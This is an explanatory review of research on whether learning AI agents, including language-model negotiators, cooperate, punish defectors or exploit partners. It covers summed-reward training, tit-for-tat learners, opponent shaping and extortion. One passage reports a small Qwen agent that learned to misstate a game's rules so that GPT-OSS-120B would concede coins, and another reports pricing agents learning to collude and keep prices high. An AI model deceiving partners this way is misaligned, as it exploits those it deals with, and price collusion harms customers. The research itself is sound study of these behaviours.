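Trained summed-reward agents can be exploited because of their goal or because they learned it badly. These causes are easier to separate in Split No-Comm, because the researchers could write a cooperator by hand. The cooperator requests all ten of an item if it values the item more than its partner does, none if its partner values it more, and five if they value it equally. The defector requests all ten of every item.

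The cooperator gets 68.3 a round against the defector, which gets 141.7. Two defectors get 82.5 each, and the rules of the game imply that two cooperators would get 127.5 each. The principals are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma again, but here a principal gains about 14.2 a round by switching from the cooperator to the defector, whichever agent the other principal has deployed.

Most of the cooperator's loss does not increase the total. In every round, one of the three items is worth the same to both players. The cooperator requests five of these and the defector requests ten, so the cooperator gets a third of them instead of half. This accounts for about 9.2 of the 14.2 it loses. If the cooperator requested all ten, it would get 77.5 against the defector without lowering the total, and two such cooperators would still divide the items equally. Training an agent only on the sum does not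 reward it for requesting all ten, because the sum is the same whoever gets those items.

Advantage Alignment agents scored 82.0 against the defector, which scored 86.5, so they did almost as well as if they had defected themselves. They averaged 109.8 with copies of themselves. But they also took advantage of the cooperator, scoring 134 to its 102.7.

### Agents trained to exploit one partner

Piche and colleagues also trained own-reward agents against a single partner that did not learn. One partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the small Qwen agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their rewards kept widening. The Qwen agent learned to misstate the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore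 worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and requested fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, had a similar result.

Neither of these models had been trained on summed reward in this game, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about summed-reward agents. It does show that an agent that is too trusting can be exploited, whatever its goal. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Advantage Alignment agents as the fixed partners, the own-reward learners ended up cooperating. This is better evidence than the table that the pairing is stable, because these learners could search for a way to exploit their partners.

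Newer models can also defect readily. *CoopEval* (2026) found that every model it tested defected throughout in social dilemmas with no added mechanism to support cooperation. The test instructed the models to pursue selfish goals, and they usually justified their choices by self-interest. A model's default behaviour therefore depends a good deal on the game and the prompt.

Training on one's own reward can still give a principal an advantage over stronger models. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way to bargain earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. The result suggests why a principal might be tempted to train on its own reward, although none of the model's opponents was a summed-reward agent.

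### Larger groups

Most tests of summed-reward agents against self-interested ones use two players. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the same conflict in large groups, though they changed the models' instructions instead of their training. They asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write either "Collective" strategies, for the good of the group, or "Selfish" ones. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more.

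The three games were a public goods game like the common fund, a game in which at least half the group has to contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game about harvesting a shared resource. The table gives the share of users with Collective strategies after 2,000 generations, and the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%):

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
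|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| **Preventing a disaster** | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| **Shared resource** | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, contributions double and the group divides the proceeds equally. A player that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so a player gains more by free-riding in the larger group. Small groups are also more likely to contain only Collective strategies. Those groups do well, which encourages others to copy them, even if Collective users in mixed groups usually earn less than Selfish ones.

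In the public goods game, the Collective strategies written by Claude and GPT were closest, on average, to a rule of contributing if at least one of three other players had just done so. Many of them could therefore withdraw their cooperation, but this did not stop Selfish strategies from spreading in large groups. Willis and colleagues caution that the results depend on how strongly users favour higher earnings, although larger groups carried more risk at every strength they tested.

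Agents can also care about only part of the group. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) trained agents in one environment where they could deplete a shared resource and another where they could leave cleaning to others. When some agents formed a clique and cared about one another's rewards, they gathered less than the agents outside it, which could exploit them. When agents cared about their neighbours in a network, at least one of the agents with the most neighbours usually gathered the least. A coalition of principals that adopted summed reward among themselves might have the same problem if their agents' restraint also benefited outsiders.

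Even if every agent trains on summed reward, they may not earn the highest total reward in a complicated environment. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues studied a simulated economy in which companies and investors face a growing risk of climate disasters (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026). They argue on theoretical grounds that Advantage Alignment finds better equilibria in this economy than training on summed reward. In Trust-and-Split, by contrast, two summed-reward agents earned almost the maximum and did better than two Advantage Alignment agents. The advantage of summed reward in self-play may therefore depend on how easily agents can learn from a shared reward.

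### A shaper that receives the sum

A summed-reward agent might resist exploitation if it could take account of how its partner learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) built an agent that can take account of its partner's learning, using a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. In their method, ShapeLLM, a "shaper" plays five episodes of 20 rounds against an own-reward learner, which updates its policy after each episode. The shaper updates its own policy only after all five, so its training takes account of how its partner changed across them.

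The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments has the same payoffs as the running example. Two own-reward learners ended up defecting and got 1 each. A shaper that maximised its own reward got 3.96 and its partner got 0.10, so the shaper had taught its partner to keep cooperating while the shaper defected.

The researchers also considered a shaper that receives the sum of both players' payoffs. They report that the equilibrium then shifted to the shaper cooperating and its partner defecting, which gives the shaper's principal 0 and the partner's principal 4. They give no measured payoffs for this variant, so this is weaker evidence than the results from Trust-and-Split. Still, it suggests that being able to shape a partner is not enough to make a summed-reward agent punish defection.

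By contrast, both agents learned to cooperate when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only one of the shaper's rewards, giving it 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. The shaper averaged 5.88, including the bonus, and its partner averaged 2.86.

Both shapers receive 6 for mutual cooperation, but only the summed-reward shaper does better by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too. The shaper with the bonus gets its highest reward from mutual cooperation, but against a defector it receives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, just as an own-reward learner would.

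## Can agents maximise the sum and punish those who do not?

A principal can give its agent two goals and a rule for switching between them. The agent maximises the summed reward while its partner does the same, and tries to lower the partner's reward if the partner stops. An agent that only maximises the summed reward won't keep punishing a persistent defector, because punishment lowers the total, but this agent will. Algorithms like this can leave a principal with no reason to switch to a different algorithm, provided the agents observe far more about one another than the players in Shah and Marden's theorem do.

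### Three requirements for a self-interested learner

In 2004, Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out what an agent should achieve for a principal who cares only about its own payoff. They consider repeated games in which the players know the payoffs and see each other's actions. For any small margin ε, they require:

- Targeted optimality: the designer chooses a class of opponents, and against any of them the agent averages within ε of the best possible response.
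- Safety: against any opponent at all, the agent averages within ε of its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does.
- Compatibility: against a copy of itself, the agent averages within ε of what it would get in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.

The agent has to meet these requirements with high probability after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially as the requirements become stricter.

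Powers and Shoham use the same prisoner's dilemma as their running example. A player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so the security level is 1. A summed-reward learner gets 0 against a permanent defector, which violates safety. It also fails targeted optimality for opponents that choose their actions with fixed probabilities, because defecting against them always gets 1 more than cooperating. It easily satisfies compatibility, since two copies get 3 each and the only equilibrium of the one-shot game gives each player 1.

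Maximising the sum fails the compatibility standard in some games. When two self-driving cars choose between the motorway and the beach road, reaching the highest total requires one car to take the beach road for a payoff of 2, although it would get 3 in the only equilibrium. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) replaced the equilibrium standard with Pareto efficiency, which means that no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for the rest. Summed-reward learners meet this standard whenever they reach the highest total, because any such improvement would raise the total.

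Tit-for-tat does better on safety. Against a permanent defector, it loses 1 in the first round and gets 1 each round after that, so its average approaches the security level. Two copies playing each other get 3 each. But tit-for-tat also gets 3 against an unconditional cooperator, when it could get 4, so it fails targeted optimality if the designer has included unconditional cooperators in the class. Whether this counts against tit-for-tat depends on whether the principal wants an agent that exploits such cooperators.

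Powers and colleagues also give an algorithm that combines maximising the sum with safety. Each copy of the algorithm starts by repeating one action for a set number of rounds and then another, so that copies can recognise one another. The copies then look for the joint plan that maximises the sum of their rewards while giving each at least its security level. If a player deviates from the plan, the others stop treating it as a partner. A copy with no partners left plays a strategy that guarantees its security level.

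This protects the agent, but it doesn't always deter the other player. In Chicken, each player can dare or yield. If only one dares, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they get 2 each, and if both dare, they get 0. Yielding guarantees 1, so an agent that must secure 1 against every opponent has to yield almost always to a player that always dares, and that player gets nearly 4. Two players can't both get 4, so at least one of them would gain by always daring. Powers and colleagues therefore conclude that two algorithms with the safety property can never form a learning equilibrium in Chicken. To deter the other player, the agent would have to dare back and accept 0. Safety and deterrence don't conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is both the safest action and the harshest punishment.

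### Efficient learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, put deterrence first. They look for a pair of algorithms that is a learning equilibrium in every game of a given size, even when the players start without knowing the payoffs. They also want the players to approach the payoffs of a Nash equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds, and any player that deviates to stop gaining from it within that time.

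Their algorithm assumes that each player sees the other's actions and payoffs. If each has k actions, the two players first try all k² combinations in a fixed order. Both now know the whole game, so they compute the same Nash equilibrium and play it from then on. If one player departs from this procedure at any stage, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff instead of pursuing its own.

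A player may deviate before the other knows the game, which makes punishment harder. The punisher then assumes that the deviator gets the lowest possible payoff from every combination of actions the two have not yet tried, and plays the strategy that would hold the deviator's payoff down if this were true. Either the punishment works, or the deviator does better than expected and reveals the payoff of a new combination. There are only k² combinations, so the deviator can't keep doing better than expected for long.

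In the version of the algorithm that maximises total surplus, the players compute the pair of actions with the highest total payoff and play it instead of an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, this pair is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, while a punished player gets at most 1. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that the players therefore do not need to pay each other in the standard symmetric dilemma.

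Other games do need side payments. On the two roads, each passenger can guarantee 3 by taking the motorway. A passenger assigned to the beach road gets only 2, and so would rather take the punishment. If the other passenger pays them 2, each ends up with 4, and punishment would leave either one worse off. Brafman and Tennenholtz make such payments part of the algorithm. No third party enforces them, but if one player doesn't pay, the other punishes it as it would for any other deviation. A suitable payment always exists, because two players who both played safe would get at least their security levels, so the highest total can't be lower than the sum of those levels.

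The cars could also take turns, which would give each an average of 4 without payment. This is an instance of the folk theorem. Crandall and Goodrich (2005) explain in *Learning to Compete, Compromise, and Cooperate in Repeated General-Sum Games* that, under this theorem, players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them at least its security level, provided they expect the game to continue with high probability. But turn-taking doesn't help if the same player always has to make the sacrifice. In Marden and colleagues' example, the row player has to accept 1/4 instead of 1/2 so that the column player can get 3/4, and only a payment would give the row player a reason to do so.

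### When players cannot see each other's payoffs

Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm does for two players what Shah and Marden proved impossible for players who see only their own actions and payoffs. Seeing the other player's actions as well is not enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games:

| | Game A, left | Game A, right | Game B, left | Game B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
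| **Bottom** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The row player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't tell the games apart. The column player does better playing right in game A and left in game B, whatever the row player does. The only equilibrium is therefore bottom-right in game A and top-left in game B.

Suppose the players are in game B, but the column player acts exactly as it would in game A. An algorithm that leads to the correct equilibrium in game A must then lead to bottom-right. The column player gets 10 instead of 9, and the row player gets 1 instead of 6. Brafman and Tennenholtz state that the version maximising the total can fail for the same reason. This resembles reward inflation, because one player benefits from being mistaken for a player with different payoffs.

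Players with identical payoffs don't have this problem. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that such players can try actions at random for long enough that every combination occurs, and then each repeat the action that went with the best payoff. Neither has to observe the other.

With more than two players, the others may need to coordinate to punish a deviator, and the number of action combinations to learn grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations.

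### Alternating between learning and acting

Trying every combination of actions is hopeless in a large environment, where agents improve their policies gradually from experience. Clifton and Riché designed an algorithm for such agents in their draft of June 2020. It works with any welfare function, including the sum, and divides time into blocks. What the agent does in each block depends on its partner's behaviour in the previous one:

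- If the partner cooperated throughout, the agent spends the first part of the block learning the policy that maximises the welfare function, and the rest of the block following it.
- If the partner deviated at any point, the agent spends the first part learning a policy that punishes the partner, and the rest following that.

After a block of punishment, the agent returns to cooperation. Clifton and Riché could have used a permanent punishment like grim trigger, but they wanted the algorithm to be forgiving.

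Clifton and Riché state a theorem that two agents using this algorithm form a learning equilibrium and converge to a policy that maximises welfare, at least locally. The theorem has two main conditions. Each agent must be able to check whether the other's actions are the ones the cooperative algorithm would have produced, which they call perfect policy monitoring. Each agent must also be able to punish the other in a way that leaves the other worse off than cooperation does. On the two roads, a car permanently assigned to the beach road would not meet the second condition.

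Further assumptions limit the disruption from learning. The estimated policies must improve fast enough, and the share of time the agents spend learning must shrink towards zero. The effects of past actions on the environment must also fade, so that no single mistake or defection has permanent consequences. Clifton and Riché call this last assumption unrealistic, and perhaps the most important obstacle to applying the framework to real agents.

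The argument for equilibrium is that punishment lowers a deviator's long-run average. In the running example, cooperation gives each principal 3 a round. If a principal switches to an agent that defects whenever its partner is cooperating, the principal gets 4 a round for one block, then 1 a round for the next. If the blocks are about equally long, it averages about 2.5, so it loses by switching.

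The theorem's conditions appear too weak to guarantee this in general. The algorithm doesn't respond to a deviation until the next block, but the proof counts the deviator's earnings in the unpunished block as if it had cooperated. Suppose the temptation payoff is 5.5 instead of 4. Mutual cooperation still has the highest total, and punishment is still worse than cooperation, but a deviator averages 3.25 over two equal blocks, more than it would earn by cooperating. Punishing for two blocks instead of one would reduce its average to 2.5.

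Other designs account for what the partner gains by deviating. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) describes an earlier design, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which deters deviation if the partner loses more when cooperation breaks down than it gains by deviating. The algorithm in *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) keeps punishing until the partner is slightly worse off than if it had not deviated.

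### Learning tit-for-tat

Agents usually see each other's actions but not the policies behind them. If a partner defects once, it may be exploiting the agent, or it may be a cooperator that is still exploring. Clifton and Riché designed a family of algorithms for this situation, called learning tit-for-tat. In the version from October 2020, which leaves out the theorem, each agent maintains four things:

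- a cooperative network, trained on R₁ + R₂
- a punishment network, trained on minus the other agent's reward
- a model of how the other agent would behave if it were learning to maximise the sum
- a flexible model fitted to what the other agent actually does

The agent compares how well its two models predict its partner's actions. If the flexible model does much better than the cooperative model, the agent concludes that the partner is not cooperating and follows the punishment network for one episode of 20 steps.

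To decide what counts as much better, the agent uses bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its own records. Suppose a cooperative partner should defect in one round out of ten while exploring, but the actual partner has defected in four of the last 20 rounds. A flexible model would estimate a defection rate of 20%. The agent repeatedly draws 20 rounds at random from this record, with repeats allowed, and checks whether the flexible model or the cooperative one predicts each sample better. The flexible model predicts better in about 79% of the samples.

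The principal has to choose a cut-off, and the agent would punish this partner at 55% but not at 95%. An honest cooperator that explores one round in ten will defect at least four times in 20 rounds about 13% of the time, so an agent with the lower cut-off might punish it unfairly. If the partner had defected in ten of the 20 rounds, the flexible model would win in about 98% of samples, and the agent would punish with either cut-off. Clifton and Riché's agents run a more elaborate version of this test, averaging the results over time to make them steadier.

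Agents also announce when they are punishing, so that the partner doesn't mistake the punishment for a defection and retaliate. An agent doesn't punish a partner that is announcing punishment. A dishonest agent could presumably exploit this by announcing a punishment its partner didn't deserve.

### Results in two games

Clifton and Riché tested learning tit-for-tat in the Coin Game and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2, so the sum of their rewards falls by 1.

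Two learning tit-for-tat agents learned to cooperate in both games. In the June experiments, they ended up taking only their own coins, while two own-reward learners never settled on cooperation. When a learning tit-for-tat agent played an own-reward learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both ended up defecting. In the Coin Game, the own-reward learner earned less than it would have against another own-reward learner, so the punishment hurt it, but the punishing agent also did very badly.

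They also built an exploiter that simulates the test on its own behaviour, defects when the simulation predicts a pass, and cooperates otherwise. This agent eventually cooperated as well, in both games.

It could still profit in the short run. Clifton and Riché had pairs of agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 4,000 steps, with different cut-offs for the test. Mutual cooperation is worth −1 a step in this game and mutual defection −2. The table gives part of their results, the row principal's average first. "Sensitive" agents use a cut-off of 55% and "cautious" agents 95%, and the exploiter assumes that its partner is cautious:

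| | Sensitive | Cautious | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **Cautious** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Two cautious agents do better than two sensitive ones, probably because they punish each other less often by mistake. But a principal gains by replacing its cautious agent with the exploiter. The best response to the exploiter is the sensitive agent, which holds it to −1.81. No pair of fixed choices is stable, even when the principals can also choose a cut-off of 75%. In the only equilibrium, the row principal deploys the cautious agent 88% of the time and the sensitive one otherwise, while the column principal deploys the sensitive agent 88% of the time and the exploiter otherwise. The row principal averages −1.23 and the column principal −1.08.

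Each average comes from ten runs, with standard errors of up to 0.1, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. All the pairs cooperated by the end of the 4,000 steps, so the losses would hardly matter over a long enough period, which fits how Clifton and Riché define payoffs in the learning game. But the losses may matter a great deal to a principal whose agent will be in use for only a few months.

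The experiments are early evidence from simple two-player environments, and they needed a lot of tuning. In the Coin Game, there may be several equally short paths to a coin, and an agent could mistake its partner for a defector because the partner took a different one. More generally, the test checks whether the partner is using a particular kind of cooperative algorithm. A partner that cooperates in some other way may fail, so the principals have to agree in advance on what cooperative learning looks like.

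### False alarms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) ran into the same problem with a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that punishes by minimising the partner's reward. The agent at first used long simulations of future play to estimate what the partner had gained by deviating. These estimates were so noisy that the agent detected defections that had not happened, so the researchers switched to comparing immediate rewards.

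*Test-then-Punish* (2026) develops the theory of using statistical tests to trigger punishment. In its strategy, players punish once any test signals a deviation, much as in grim trigger. The equilibrium can break down if false alarms get cooperating players punished or if missed deviations leave defectors unpunished.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm much more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 tests is 64%. If punishment is permanent, two honest agents would usually stop cooperating within those 20 tests. *Test-then-Punish* therefore uses "anytime" tests, which limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole game however often the agents check.

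Limited punishments reduce the harm from each false alarm, and an agent can also overlook small offences. The algorithm in *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* punishes only deviations that substantially lower its own payoff, since leniency can sometimes end cycles of unnecessary punishment. But a partner's deviations then go unpunished if the loss they cause is just below the threshold.

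### What punishment costs

An agent loses reward if it keeps forgiving a partner that never reforms. The algorithm in Clifton and Riché's theorem returns to cooperation after every block of punishment. Against a permanent defector in the running example, its reward would alternate between 0 and 1, and would average 0.5 if the blocks were equally long. This is below the security level of 1, so the algorithm violates Powers and Shoham's safety requirement. Lengthening the punishment after each repeated offence would bring the average closer to 1. In the experiment with an own-reward learner, play settled on mutual defection, so the agent presumably detected new defections quickly enough to keep punishing.

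Punishment can also harm people outside the game. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), agents that set prices learned to keep them high. When the researcher made one agent undercut its rival, the two agents' average price showed one period of punishment and then gradually returned to its earlier level. This is close to the forgiving punishment that Clifton and Riché wanted, which restores cooperation, but here cooperation keeps prices high for customers. Firms whose agents maximise joint profit and punish price cuts are operating a cartel. Maximising the sum can be bad for everyone else because it covers only the players' rewards.

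*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a way to detect agents that have learned to punish. An agent has learned to punish if its behaviour depends on whether the other agent defected earlier, so the test compares how likely it is to take each action after the other agent defects and after the other agent cooperates. Principals could use the same test before deployment to check that an agent does punish.

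### The need to see the other agent's rewards

Learning tit-for-tat relies on the other agent's rewards in nearly everything it does. The agent adds them to its own to train the cooperative network, reverses their sign to train the punishment network, and uses the sum again to predict how a cooperative partner would behave. Clifton and Riché say that perhaps their most restrictive assumption is that the agents know each other's reward functions.

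An agent can sometimes detect a deviation without knowing its partner's rewards. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) gives a test that a player can use to check whether the others are behaving as it believes they are. The test uses only the player's belief and its own observations, and can be made as reliable as desired with enough data. But the agent still has to know what its partner should be doing, and when the standard is the highest total, that depends on the partner's rewards. Two agents that enforce different welfare functions could even punish each other when both are trying to cooperate.

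Rival firms can often see each other's prices but not each other's costs, so an agent may have to rely on what the other principal reports. Clifton and Riché acknowledge that principals would have an incentive to misrepresent their rewards. Suppose player 1's principal in Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma inflates its reported rewards as in their proof, so that the reported total is highest when player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. If player 2 uses learning tit-for-tat and believes the report, it will learn to cooperate with a defector. It will also have no reason to punish player 1, because player 1's defection helps maximise the reported total.

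## Can agents that maximise their own reward learn to cooperate?

Agents that enforce summed reward as the goal have to know one another's rewards, and their goal differs from their principals'. With opponent shaping, an agent still maximises only its own reward, as a self-interested principal would want, but as it learns, it accounts for how its actions change what the other agents learn. If it can teach a partner that defecting brings less reward than cooperating, it has a selfish reason to cooperate.

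### Looking one step ahead of the other learner

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced the idea with an algorithm called LOLA. A LOLA agent accounts for its partner's next learning step rather than treating the partner as fixed. It makes the small change to its policy that would most raise its own reward after that step, including the change's effect on the step itself.

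Consider again an agent that cooperates by default and answers a defection by defecting in the next round with probability x. Its partner defects in any round with probability d, and each round has a 90% chance of leading to another. With the running payoffs, the agent averages V₁ a round and its partner averages V₂:

V₁ = 3 − 3d + 0.9xd

V₂ = 3 + d − 2.7xd

Ordinary training on V₁ changes x in proportion to its derivative, 0.9d. This is zero if the partner never defects, so nothing then keeps the agent ready to retaliate. LOLA adds a second term, in which η is the size of the partner's learning step:

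η · (∂V₁/∂d) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂d) = η · (−3 + 0.9x) · (−2.7)

The first factor is what the agent loses when its partner defects more. The second is how much retaliation reduces the partner's gain from defecting. Both are negative, so the product is positive (8.1η when x is 0). Even while nobody is defecting, a LOLA agent therefore becomes more willing to punish defection. A population of tit-for-tat players can otherwise drift towards unconditional cooperation during such periods.

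This simplified agent can't defect unprovoked. A real agent can, so the second term also has to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. It did in Foerster and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection pays −2. Two own-reward learners ended up near −2, while two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat.

Foerster and colleagues also tested something close to the adoption standard. Each agent gained by switching from own-reward learning to LOLA, but gained nothing more by anticipating its partner's LOLA step. They suggest that a pair of LOLA agents is therefore stable, at least among learning rules of this type.

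LOLA needs the partner's policy parameters, or an estimate of them. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) note in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that it did significantly worse with estimates. Piche and colleagues add that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models.

### The Advantage Alignment update

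Advantage Alignment, the method behind the reciprocating agents in Trust-and-Split, has a similar effect without simulating the partner's learning step. Duque and colleagues change one quantity in standard policy-gradient training. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average prospects in that situation, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. For agent 1 at time t, they replace the advantage A¹ₜ with:

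A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …) · A²ₜ

The first term is the agent's own advantage, as in ordinary training. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage from the same round. The bracket adds up the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting for more, so it is positive if the agent has done well lately and negative if it has done badly. The designer uses β to set the strength of the whole added term.

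The past matters because the agent's present action changes how much reward the partner gets from its earlier moves. Benefiting the partner now teaches it to repeat moves that helped the agent, and harming it now teaches it to stop making moves that hurt the agent.

Suppose both agents in the running example have been cooperating half the time, so each expects a payoff of 2 a round. Let γ be 0.9 and β be 1, and suppose we count only immediate payoffs and one past round. Averaged over the partner's possible moves, cooperating in the current round has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner. Defecting has an advantage of +0.5 for the agent and −1.5 for its partner.

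If the partner exploited the agent in the last round, the agent got 0 instead of 2, so its advantage was −2. The weight on the partner's advantage is then 0.9 × 0.9 × (−2) = −1.62. Cooperating scores −0.5 − 1.62 × 1.5 = −2.93 and defecting scores +2.93, so training makes the agent more likely to defect after being exploited.

If both cooperated in the last round, the agent got 3, an advantage of +1, and the weight is +0.81. Cooperating now scores −0.5 + 0.81 × 1.5, or about +0.72, so training makes cooperation more likely. The table compares these weights with those of the two simpler learners:

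| | Weight on partner's advantage | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own-reward learner** | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Summed-reward learner** | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Advantage Alignment, after exploitation** | −1.62 | −2.93 | +2.93 |
| **Advantage Alignment, after mutual cooperation** | +0.81 | +0.72 | −0.72 |

A summed-reward learner weights its partner's interests the same whatever the partner has done, whereas Advantage Alignment lets the weight rise, fall and change sign. If β were below about 0.41, the agent in this example would defect even after its partner had treated it well. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, every run ended in greedy play.

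Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, because no action the agents take there has an advantage. They present this as a guarantee of stability, but permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term gives agents that have settled on it no incentive to leave. This may partly explain why two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs turned greedy.

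The bracket also measures how well the agent has done, regardless of who was responsible, so an agent that has merely been unlucky will start to harm an innocent partner. In the version for larger groups, which Duque and colleagues apply to their simulated economy, the same bracket multiplies every other agent's advantage, so a single exploiter can lead the agent to harm all the others.

Zhou and colleagues' agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance for each partner. The balance is how much the partner's actions have raised or lowered the Reciprocator's expected reward, minus what the Reciprocator has done in return. The Reciprocator receives a bonus for actions that affect the partner in the same direction as the balance, which encourages it to help when the balance is positive and punish when it is negative. The punishment ends once the balance is settled. To calculate these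 balances, the Reciprocator has to observe everyone's rewards.

Advantage Alignment has nonetheless worked in one larger group. In a game where seven agents harvest apples that regrow only if other apples remain nearby, Duque and colleagues placed five copies of their agent among two exploiters. The copies averaged 1.63, on a scale where random play scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. These figures come from the best of ten training runs.

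### Shapers that extort

An agent that can teach its partner to cooperate doesn't have to cooperate as much itself. Suppose a shaper in the running example always defects after its partner defects, but cooperates only 40% of the time after its partner cooperates. In the long run, the partner averages 1.2 a round if it always cooperates and 1 if it always defects, so a self-interested learner should cooperate. The shaper then averages 3.6, for a total of 4.8, compared with 6 under mutual cooperation.

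William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind, called extortion, in 2012. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built an agent that learns them. Their method, M-FOS, treats each whole game as a single move in a longer one. After each game, the partner learns from what happened and the agent chooses its policy for the next, for up to 100 games. The agent maximises its total reward over all the games and does not require access to the partner's learning rule.

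In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its partner, which maximised its own reward, had learned to cooperate. It then alternated between extortion and plain defection. M-FOS earned an average reward of −0.51, better than mutual cooperation would give, while its partner averaged −2.14, worse than mutual defection would give. The partner did badly because it learned in small steps and was always adapting to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

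The Coin Game result was more lopsided. M-FOS gained 44.26 while its own-reward partner lost 24.62. Two own-reward learners got 4.25 each, and two M-FOS agents got 20.56 each. Even with the extortion, the mixed pair's total (19.64) was higher than that of two own-reward learners (8.50), but it was less than half that of two M-FOS agents (41.12).

### Why two shapers can still cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why agents that extort weaker learners still cooperate with each other, based on experiments with different training partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

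Shapers that trained against own-reward learners learned to extort them, even if the shapers began as pure defectors. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. This may be because an extortioner gives another extortioner the same incentive to cooperate as it gives any other partner. If both agents used the 40% strategy, cooperation would soon die out and each would average 1. Either agent could raise its own average to 1.2 by always cooperating while the other kept using the strategy.

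Shapers that trained only with other shapers from the start never escaped mutual defection. They never saw a partner learn, so they could not discover that retaliation could change a partner's behaviour. Groups containing both shapers and own-reward learners did learn to cooperate. The shapers learned to influence their partners by playing against own-reward learners, and learned not to demand too much by playing against each other.

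This also explains LOLA's success. LOLA simulates its partner as an own-reward learner, starting from the partner's actual policy. After one or a few simulated steps, the simulated partner is still much like the real one, which is itself a shaper. After many steps, it has become a pliable learner that is easy to extort. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents earned less when they simulated more steps, because each tried to extort the other.

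Their own algorithm observes a partner's learning instead of simulating it. The partner updates its policy from a batch of B games played in parallel, so an action in one game has only about 1/B of the influence on that update. But the updated policy then affects all B games that follow. The algorithm therefore credits each action with later rewards across the whole batch, which earlier methods failed to do properly.

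The training method uses only the agent's own observations and rewards, and it doesn't tell the agent what kind of partner it has. A principal could supply the mixture of training partners itself, so cooperation doesn't depend on real companies deploying naive agents. The trained shaper could still extort any naive agents it met.

### Guessing the other agent's rewards

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that is intended to produce conditional cooperation without the agent seeing its partner's rewards. The agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each action, then uses its own reward estimates with the roles reversed to judge how good the outcome is for the partner.

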